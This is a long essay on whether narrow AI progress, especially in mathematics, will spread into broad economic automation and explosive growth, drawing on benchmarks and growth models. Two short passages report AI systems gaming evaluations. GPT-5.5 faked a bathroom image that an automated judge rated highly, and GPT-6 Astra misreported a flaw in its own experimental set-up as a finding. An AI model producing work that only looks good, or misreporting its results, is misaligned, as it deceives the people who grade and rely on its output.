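The strongest results of 2026 are in mathematics, where results are easiest to check. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

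These results show how far AI can go in a checkable field, but they are weak evidence about other work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks. Progress is also uneven across checkable fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

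Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, who calls the model "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with uneven abilities.

Protein design is a better test of breadth, because success depends on laboratory results. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. Biologists usually use specialised models for this, and such models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

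At a success rate of 11%, a laboratory that tested 20 designs would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that bound, if each design had the same independent chance. But binding is only an early and relatively cheap check on the way to a medicine. Finding out whether the protein is safe and helps patients takes much longer, and greater skill at designing proteins does not shorten the time patients take to respond.

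### Tests of professional work

Two tests from October 2025 gave very different impressions of how well AI does professional work. *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), gave models tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The best models produced work approaching the experts' in quality. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on complete freelance projects, such as floor plans, 3D models and animated advertisements. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them.

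According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the freelance test contains 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, or nearly $600 each on average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, though the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. This sixfold rise came in work that has no simple automatic check. Some of the gain came from a better set-up, in which each agent had up to 24 hours and a second agent criticised its drafts. Anthropic has since released stronger models than the one that scored 15.8%, so the current figure is probably higher.

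Longer freelance projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. Models finished in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, yet failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. METR calculates its time horizons on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, so a horizon of 27 hours on software tasks gives little guidance about freelance work in general.

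Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. It tested six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. A person would still have to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a human had submitted it. However, it had dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because AI could now usually do it.

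In November, OpenAI made a stronger claim, advertising "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Both claims could be true if OpenAI means industry standards for well-specified documents. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes report, OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, which makes it harder to compare that model with the 2025 results.

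*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in 11 valuable fields, including law, biology, finance and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. That low score is not necessarily a sign of narrow ability, because the test was meant to be very hard and its fields also include software engineering and AI self-improvement. The ranking of the models is more informative. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall even though it is weak at software engineering, so the best model for programming is not necessarily the best for other work.

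Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and the freelance test are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already decided what needs doing and gathered the files. Even a perfect score would therefore not show whether AI could do all the work of a profession.

### What carries over from training

A model that trains on mathematics might learn general habits of reasoning that help it elsewhere. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies learned from mathematics problems, with answers checked automatically. Others learned from open-ended conversation, with replies scored by a "reward model", a second AI system trained to predict which answers people prefer.

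| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Trained on mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Trained on conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems carried over very well to programming, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation a good deal, but by less than half as much as training directly on conversation did. Using a larger number of checkable questions did not seem to improve conversation further. A model trained on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, scored 30.3 on conversation, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics.

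The result in the other direction is more encouraging for broad progress. Training on conversation improved models' mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, so a company can improve a model's reasoning without a perfect way to check its answers. But the experiment used small models and single replies, and an AI system judged the conversations, so it does not show whether a leading model that gets better at AI research would also get better at handling a month-long legal case.

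A reward model works only as well as it distinguishes good work from bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with human graders on older models. The judge scored two newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9% when human graders gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file and see that the bathroom modeled there was crude. Training an AI system to satisfy such a judge could easily teach it to make work that only looks good.

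Robotics offers evidence from much larger models. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that sells robot evaluations, combines many tests of robot control into one index. General language models, which control a robot by writing code, now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. The top system's odds of beating a fixed older system rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold over the previous twelve months. But on the hardest tasks with real robots, the best language model fully finishes only one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

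Across 21 language models, those that are better at coding tend to be better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). This suggests that skill does carry over, although larger and better-funded models could simply be better at both. Better coding was not the main cause of the latest jump in robot control. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 317 points above GPT-6 Astra's, but its average coding percentile was only 86, compared with 79. Google's Gemini 4 improved more at coding between two versions, from 64 to 84, but its robot rating rose by only 70 points.

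Playground believes that AI companies have been training their models specifically for robots, though its public data cannot confirm this. If so, general skill accounts for part of the models' performance with robots, and direct training accounts for much of the rest. Companies could repeat this in other fields, and faster AI research might make each attempt cheaper. They would still need a way to score results in each field, and scoring is much easier for folding a towel than for managing a department.

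### Methods that learn from little data

The best argument that narrow progress would become broad is that it might produce AI systems that learn more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep updating the model while it is in use. Such a model could learn a job much as a new employee does, from a few dozen corrected attempts instead of millions of automatic checks. People learn language from far less text than models do, so learning can probably be made much more efficient.

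Automated researchers could work on this problem even if they were good only at checkable tasks. They could invent an unfamiliar programming language, count how many examples a model needs to master it, and look for algorithms that need fewer. Such an algorithm might also work in law or design. It would help most where feedback is prompt but expensive, because a few expert corrections would be enough. It would help less in medicine or management, where even one useful result can take years.

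Today's models are poor at learning this way. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, the model produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer would have made a clean, simple one. Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that AI agents will keep finding measurable improvements to algorithms while remaining bad at the major breakthroughs that efficient learning may require.

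AI research needs some judgement that is hard to check, which makes a purely narrow explosion less likely. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported this as a discovery about the models it was testing. A company could not safely hand over all its research to a system that makes such mistakes. If a system learned to notice flawed set-ups, that ability would probably also be useful in other sciences and in business. But a company might speed up its research without solving this problem if easily measured improvements brought enough progress.

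A direct test would measure how many examples a model needs to learn an occupation its developers had not trained it for. Researchers could choose several occupations, keep the tasks secret, and give successive models 10, 100 or 1,000 examples with corrections from a professional. Other professionals would grade the work without knowing who produced it. If the number needed to reach a professional standard fell from 1,000 to 10 over a few generations of models, in law and design as well as programming, that would be strong evidence that narrow progress was becoming broad. Rising scores on existing tests would be much weaker evidence, since a company can also raise them by collecting more training data for each field.

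## The economic case that gains would spread to every industry

If AI becomes good at many kinds of work, there is a simple argument that the gains would reach every industry at about the same time:

1. Every industry runs partly on thinking. Mines need surveyors, hospitals need people to read scans, and both need managers.
2. AI does this kind of work cheaply, and a company that has trained one good model can run as many copies as it has chips for.
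3. An improvement to the model therefore reaches all its users together.
4. Research in every field also consists largely of thinking, so drills and medical scanners start to improve faster too.
5. The extra output pays for more chips, laboratories and robots, which lead to more research and more output.

Human expertise spreads far more slowly. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and that training doesn't help with finding copper. But step 3 assumes broad abilities that today's models only partly have, and step 5, which economists have studied most, has to be strong enough to turn a one-time gain into accelerating growth.

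### Automating production and automating research

A firm today can double its machines, but without more workers it gets much less than twice the output. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work out what would happen if machines could do all the work of production. Output would then be proportional to the number of machines, and some of that output would be more machines:

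growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of machinery + productivity growth − wear

Suppose $100 of machinery produces $50 of output a year. Each year the economy invests 40% of its output, productivity grows by 3% and 5% of the machinery wears out. Output then grows by 18% a year. After about 23 years, productivity has doubled, so $100 of machinery produces $100 of output a year and growth has risen to 38%. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, because the growth rate rises without limit but is still finite at any given date. In their "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite within a finite time.

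Automating research can produce singular growth even if people still do all the production. Better technology raises output, the output pays for more AI researchers, and they improve the technology further. In the simplest case, with λ equal to 1, this happens if *r* is above 1, the same condition as for software. But Bloom and his co-authors estimate that *r* is only about a third for the economy as a whole.

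*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), therefore treats the two kinds of automation very differently. With an *r* of a third and a constant population, automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth. If the population instead grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

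Automating production has a much more reliable effect. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so if machines replaced all labour, machinery's share of income could rise from about a third to 95%. In the standard model, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to machinery. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% with a machinery share of a third but 20% with a share of 95%. In this calculation, the scarcity of land and minerals keeps growth from rising further, but 20% a year is about double the pace China kept up for three decades after 1978.

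Partial automation of both could also be enough. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for singular growth that simplifies to:

*r* × share of research automated > 1 − share of production automated

| Share of research automated | Share of production needed if *r* is 1/3 | Share of production needed if *r* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | over 92% | over 75% |
| 50% | over 83% | over 50% |
| 75% | over 75% | over 25% |
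| 100% | over 67% | any |

A third of income now goes to machinery. If we take that as the share of production already automated, explosive growth would require automating just over two-thirds of research with an *r* of 1, or transforming the whole economy with an *r* of a third. The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that only people can do limit growth, and partial automation cannot make it explosive.

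There are reasons to expect *r* to rise once AI does the research. As the research workforce has grown, it has taken in less able people, and AI companies could avoid this by copying their best system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that without this decline in average ability, *r* would be about three-fifths, still below 1. They also suggest that one large AI system might combine ideas better than many human minds, though nobody has measured by how much.

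Even a temporary boost could be large. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could, by one calculation, run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a decade, though companies would use much of it for other things.

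Incentives could work against the boost. Inventors usually profit from an invention only until somebody improves on it, so if improvements arrived constantly, there would be little profit in making them. In one model that Aghion and his co-authors studied, AI does the first step of each invention and people do the second. Speeding up the first step makes the second less rewarding, so people do less of it and growth can slow. The objection is weaker where governments pay for research or a company uses its inventions privately.

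Aghion and colleagues also consider what would happen if an intelligence explosion came first. They divide work into cognitive and physical tasks and suppose that machines become good without limit at the cognitive ones. If production still needs physical work, the direct effect on output could be modest. Output explodes only if the machines also invent ways to make physical work vastly more productive, and natural laws might prevent this. For example, they limit how efficient a power plant can be.

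### When research in one field speeds up research in another

All these models treat technology as a single quantity, but software, chips and batteries improve at different rates, and advances in one help improve the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) represents research as a network of sectors, where progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive.

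The network contains two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, for instance, better software speeds up chip research, and better chips speed up software research. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra income pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A sector that could not keep accelerating alone might do so as part of the network.

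To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI does all software research, and *r* for software is 0.8. If chips don't improve, each doubling of AI research effort eventually brings 0.8 of a doubling in software, so progress slows down. Now suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, where *r* is 5. The same doubling of AI effort then adds 5% × 5, or 0.25, of a doubling in chip performance. Better software and better chips both increase the research that AI can do, so the total is 1.05 doublings, just enough for progress to accelerate.

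| *r* for software | *r* for chips | Share of chip research automated | Combined strength | Progress without outside growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0% | 0.80 | slows |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5% | 1.05 | accelerates |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5% | 0.95 | slows |
| 0.8 | 3 | 10% | 1.10 | accelerates |
| 0.4 | 5 | 5% | 0.65 | slows |

The economic loop would raise the value in every row. If each 1% improvement in AI also earned enough to buy 0.3% more chips for research, AI research effort would rise by 1.3% instead of 1%. The value in the third row would then be about 1.24, and progress would accelerate.

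In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors automate all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation reaches infinity within six years. The example suggests why so little automation outside software is enough. If software is already close to the threshold, a small contribution from other sectors can carry the whole network over it. If returns to software research are well below 1, as in the last row, automating 5% of other research makes little difference.

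The result therefore depends heavily on the strength of the software loop and on AI taking over all software research. According to METR, AI had not done so at Anthropic by October 2026, and the six years start only once it has. New chips and laboratories must also come into use quickly enough. Ord's point about minimum round times also applies here, so actual growth could be extremely fast but would not become infinite.

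Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors also found that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This condition is demanding, and observations from software research alone can't show that it holds in laboratories, mines and hospitals.

### The loops through chips

Chips are the most direct link between AI and physical industry. The Forethought institute's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself.

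| Loop | What AI does | Estimate of *r* | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Writes better algorithms and produces better data | around 1 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Does the research and design work of the chip industry | comfortably above 1 | about 65% |
| Chip production | Runs the robots that build factories and make chips | above 1 | about 80% |

These percentages leave out regulation, cultural resistance and other human obstacles, so the overall chances would be lower.

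The chip technology estimate starts from an *r* of about 5 for all the industry's research spending. If thinking accounts for 60% of that spending, *r* for thinking alone is about 3. The estimate doubles this to 6, because extra computing power can train a better model as well as run more copies, and then cuts it to about 4 because the easier improvements have already been made. Deferring to experts who think current chip technology is near its physical limits would reduce it further. Each adjustment is plausible, but the estimate depends on so much judgement that it shows little more than that *r* is probably above 1.

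If robots can do everything needed to build robots and chip factories, chip production has an *r* of 1 before any invention, because twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. Even a slight improvement in the robots raises *r* above 1. Scarcer raw materials lower it, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

They add the *r* values together, as in the example with two sectors, and put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would already be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Their figures are lower, which makes sense because the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three are weaker if extra intelligence helps little with research.

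A round can also be slow even when *r* is high, because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. The production loop is therefore the most likely of the three to accelerate but probably the slowest to start.

### How fast factories could build more factories

The same reasoning applies to the rest of industry. If AI can control robots well enough to run mines, power plants and factories, those facilities can produce everything needed to build more of themselves. The growth rate then depends on how long they take to make a complete copy.

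In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) estimates the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if robots and chips replaced human workers. He applies a method of the mathematician John von Neumann to the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and to companion tables that list each industry's buildings and equipment.

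He finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change this, because they make up a small part of total output. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. This growth would not require new inventions or self-improving AI.

The speed comes mainly from reinvestment. The United States now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would be pointless without people to work in them. Robots would remove that limit, and they could be cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks.

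The start would be slower, because hardly any of these robots exist. In Binder's simulations, which begin from today's economy, overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors competed for machinery and construction workers.

Binder's result is useful because it relies on measurements of how industries fit together. Its weakest assumption is that robots can take over every job in those industries at a modest cost. Today's AI models complete only about one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks described earlier. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it until output had grown 20-fold. His reply holds only if those workers have the right skills and live in the right places.

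In Binder's calculation, the fastest-growing economy would consist mostly of machinery, materials and energy, and he says its growth doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers. The calculation therefore doesn't show that every industry would gain. Factories could double their output every year while court cases took as long as they do now. Hospitals would get cheaper buildings and equipment, but not necessarily more nurses.

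Binder's yearly doublings assume the production methods of 2017, and new technology could make them much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human labor, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They also discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. That case depends on manufacturing methods that nobody has developed, and existing industries offer little evidence for it.

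An industrial explosion would soon run into natural limits. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. That leaves plenty of room at present rates of growth, but if energy use doubled every year, it would grow 5,000-fold in a little over 12 years. An industrial explosion could transform the economy in that time, but it could not continue much longer without expanding beyond Earth.

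### A century of technology in a decade

Physical growth would be faster still if technology improved at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would probably bring as much technological progress in less than ten years as occurred in the past hundred.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" starts from the growth in human research effort, which is about 4% a year. It estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run it grows 2.5-fold. Together these would allow AI work to grow 25-fold each year. This growth makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a small part of it, but once AI matches the combined effort of human researchers, the total starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

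Using the kind of equation described earlier, which accounts for duplicated work and new ideas getting harder to find, they calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, which comes to almost 10 million-fold in ten years.

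The gap between 600 and 10 million leaves a great deal of room for error, but a larger number may not solve the most serious problem, which is that drug trials take time and experiments need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth to 10,000-fold. That may well be generous if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, but if it mostly cannot, no amount of thinking would be enough. They reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. That should help a good deal in materials science, but much less in finding out whether a drug is safe over 20 years.

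They also point out that the overall pace is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology could together supply a century of progress even if medicine made none. The average is a reasonable measure of technology as a whole, but a high average would not help patients waiting for a treatment if medicine made no progress.

### Growth over thousands of years

The steady economic growth of the past century is unusual over a longer period, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill illustrate with the doublings of the world's population. An economy that doubles every year sounds absurd when compared with the past century alone.

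| Year | World population | Years until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | not yet reached |

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that population was both a cause and a result of technological progress. More people have more ideas, everyone can use a good idea, and for most of history better technology allowed the world to feed more people. David Roodman later fitted a curve to estimates of world output over thousands of years and found that the curve reached infinity within a few decades of the present.

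The acceleration stopped because people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more researchers. Supporters of the economic case think AI could restore this loop, because an economy that can manufacture workers can again turn extra output into more researchers, and do so much faster than families can raise children.

This is a good reason not to treat growth of 2% or 3% a year as a natural law, but weak evidence about future growth. Critics such as Ben Garfinkel point out that figures for the distant past are very unreliable, and a smooth curve fitted to them can suggest a regularity that was not there. Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with an abrupt jump between each. If he is right, another jump is possible, but past growth doesn't point to infinite growth. The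 table also shows how such trends end. The population projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion, so the next doubling, to 12.8 billion, may never happen.

### Whether research or ordinary work matters more

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that AI could greatly speed up economic growth, but they argue that most of its value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from automating research. They reject the usual story, in which a company first builds a country of geniuses in a data centre and then uses their discoveries to transform everything else.

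Growth models give this view considerable support. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not. Binder's model produces a doubling every year without any research. Research employs only about 10 million people worldwide, so the market for doing all other work is far larger. That comparison somewhat understates the value of research, because one person's discovery can benefit everyone.

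The best reply comes from the network model. If software research is close to the threshold, fully automating it could set off explosive growth while AI does only 5% of the research in other fields. But this reply holds only if *r* for software is near or above 1, whereas the case for broad automation holds even with the much lower economy-wide figure. Erdil and Barnett's argument about where growth would come from is therefore safer, provided that machines can do the work.

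That proviso gives research a larger role than their view suggests, because somebody has to develop those machines. Robots are already strong and precise enough for many jobs. They mainly lack good control, a problem that AI research can work on. Trammell and Korinek think automated research would let machines do every kind of production sooner. Even a burst of research that later faded could then lead to permanently faster growth, because robots would by then be building more robots.

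## Why tasks that resist automation may hold back the whole economy

Many economists accept that AI will become extremely capable but still expect only modest growth. Producing almost anything takes many different tasks, and doing most of them very well does not make up for being slow at the rest. A building firm that got perfect architectural drawings for free would still have to wait for its plumbers. Economists call a task that holds up production, like the plumbing in this example, a weak link.

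In 1993 Michael Kremer published his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how the seals turned brittle in record cold and leaked. The shuttle exploded, and better engines would not have made up for the bad seals.

### When one task cannot replace another

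Suppose an economy has two groups of tasks with equal weight, each starting with an output of 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, total output is:

total output = 1 ÷ (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the outputs of the two groups. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive, total output rises to 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If AI makes that group infinitely productive, the first term disappears and total output reaches only 2. If the infinitely productive group instead covered 90% of tasks, the remaining term would be 0.1 and output would rise tenfold.

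These figures assume that the people whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else. Output rises much further if they move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks automated without limit | Output if displaced workers do nothing else | Output if they take up the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last column assumes that the remaining tasks need only labour and that anybody can do them equally well. (Tadepalli's model of AI research makes a similar assumption about researchers.) An accountant cannot become an electrician in a week, so the realistic case falls between the two columns. In both columns, output stays finite as long as some tasks still need people.

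### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described how weak links affect prices and spending. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. Products from sectors that improve quickly get cheaper, and unless people buy a great deal more of them, those sectors shrink as a share of spending. Charles I. Jones (2025) writes in his slides that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

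Suppose two sectors each start with half of all spending, again with an elasticity of 0.5. Productivity grows by 10% a year in the first and 1% in the second, so the economy initially grows by 5.5% a year. After about 27 years, the price of the first sector's products relative to the second's has fallen to a tenth of its starting level, and the first sector's share of spending has fallen to 24%. The economy now grows by 3.2% a year. After another 27 years, the share is 9% and growth is 1.8%, although productivity in the first sector is still growing by 10% a year.

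Farming followed this path. About two in five American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty do now. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that American farm productivity grew by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, nearly three times as fast as in private business as a whole. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives computing as a more recent example. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

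The cost disease has been mild so far. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories with the fastest-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information-technology categories gained share as their prices fell, so categories that get cheaper do not always lose share.

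### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much weak links have held back growth. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. They estimate that in American private business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Making machines faster at a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping, because the remaining tasks limit production.

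Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one over time. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The results depend heavily on the estimates. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' yearly advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

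According to the draft, its numbers may change, and they already have. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a February summary, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The general finding, that growth requires machines to keep taking over new tasks, seems much more reliable than the 87% figure.

### Infinite software, and infinite thinking

The same approach gives a quick estimate of what AI could add to output if it became infinitely productive at one kind of work:

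output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is that work's share of the economy and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software makes up about 2% of American output. "Cognitive labour" in the table means half of all paid work, or a third of output.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
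| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Jones used the software example in a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, saying that infinite software would make people just 2% richer. In an essay with the same title, Jones (2026) argues that AI could well speed up growth, but that the large gains won't come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He notes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

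The 2% figure is correct for the work that software does today, but it leaves out most of what people expect from AI. If better software can also drive lorries or design medicines, it affects a much larger share of the economy. The cognitive column covers more of that share, but assumes that displaced workers produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already doing it, the 19% gain would rise to about 48%.

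Neither calculation allows for new inventions. Infinite cognitive labour would include infinitely many researchers, and if they found ways to automate the physical tasks too, the gain would be far larger. The table is therefore a better guide to AI's early effects than to its long-run ones.

### Projections with a feedback loop

Jones and Tonetti add this feedback in a second model. Automation raises output, some of that output funds research, and the research leads to more automation. They run the model with two sets of numbers.

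| | AI continues the historical pattern | All industries automate like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | no visible difference for 75 years | infinite income before 2060 |

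In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at its old rate. In the second, growth becomes far faster than anything in American history, so even a scenario called "slow" in this debate can involve growth that would astonish most economists. Newer figures in Jones's May talk put growth in the second case at 13% a year by 2040, which would double output in under six years.

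For the strength of the feedback, Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

strength ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × share of human tasks automated per year) ÷ 3%

Growth accelerates without limit if its strength, calculated as (0.5% + 1.43 × the yearly automation rate) / 3%, is above 1. The 0.5% is how much people improve at their tasks each year, 3% is the starting growth rate of total output, and 1.43 reflects an elasticity of 0.3. The historical automation rate of 1.7% gives a strength just below 1, and the computer industry's rate gives about 2. The dividing line is an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, so the economy may have been very close to it for decades. Crossing it slightly would change little for a long time, because acceleration near the line is extremely slow.

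*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, by Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), is more pessimistic. They conclude that an explosion is not imminent, because in their simulations it occurs only with very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. But they looked only at AI that helps with research and dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction, so their simulations leave out the case that worries or excites most other authors.

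### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus asked what economic data would look like if growth were about to take off. In his model, whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily "information capital", such as computers and software, can replace labour and other inputs. If the elasticity is below 1, even enormous progress in computing eventually becomes irrelevant to growth. If it is above 1, information capital takes over production and growth rises without limit. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years.

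He defined the singularity as the point when growth passes 20% a year. In the simulation, this happens when owners of capital receive about 80% of all income. He then checked six signs in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear; the estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No; it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
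| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but at its recent pace it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No; the ratio had slowly fallen |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate |
| Productivity takes off outside the technology industry | No |

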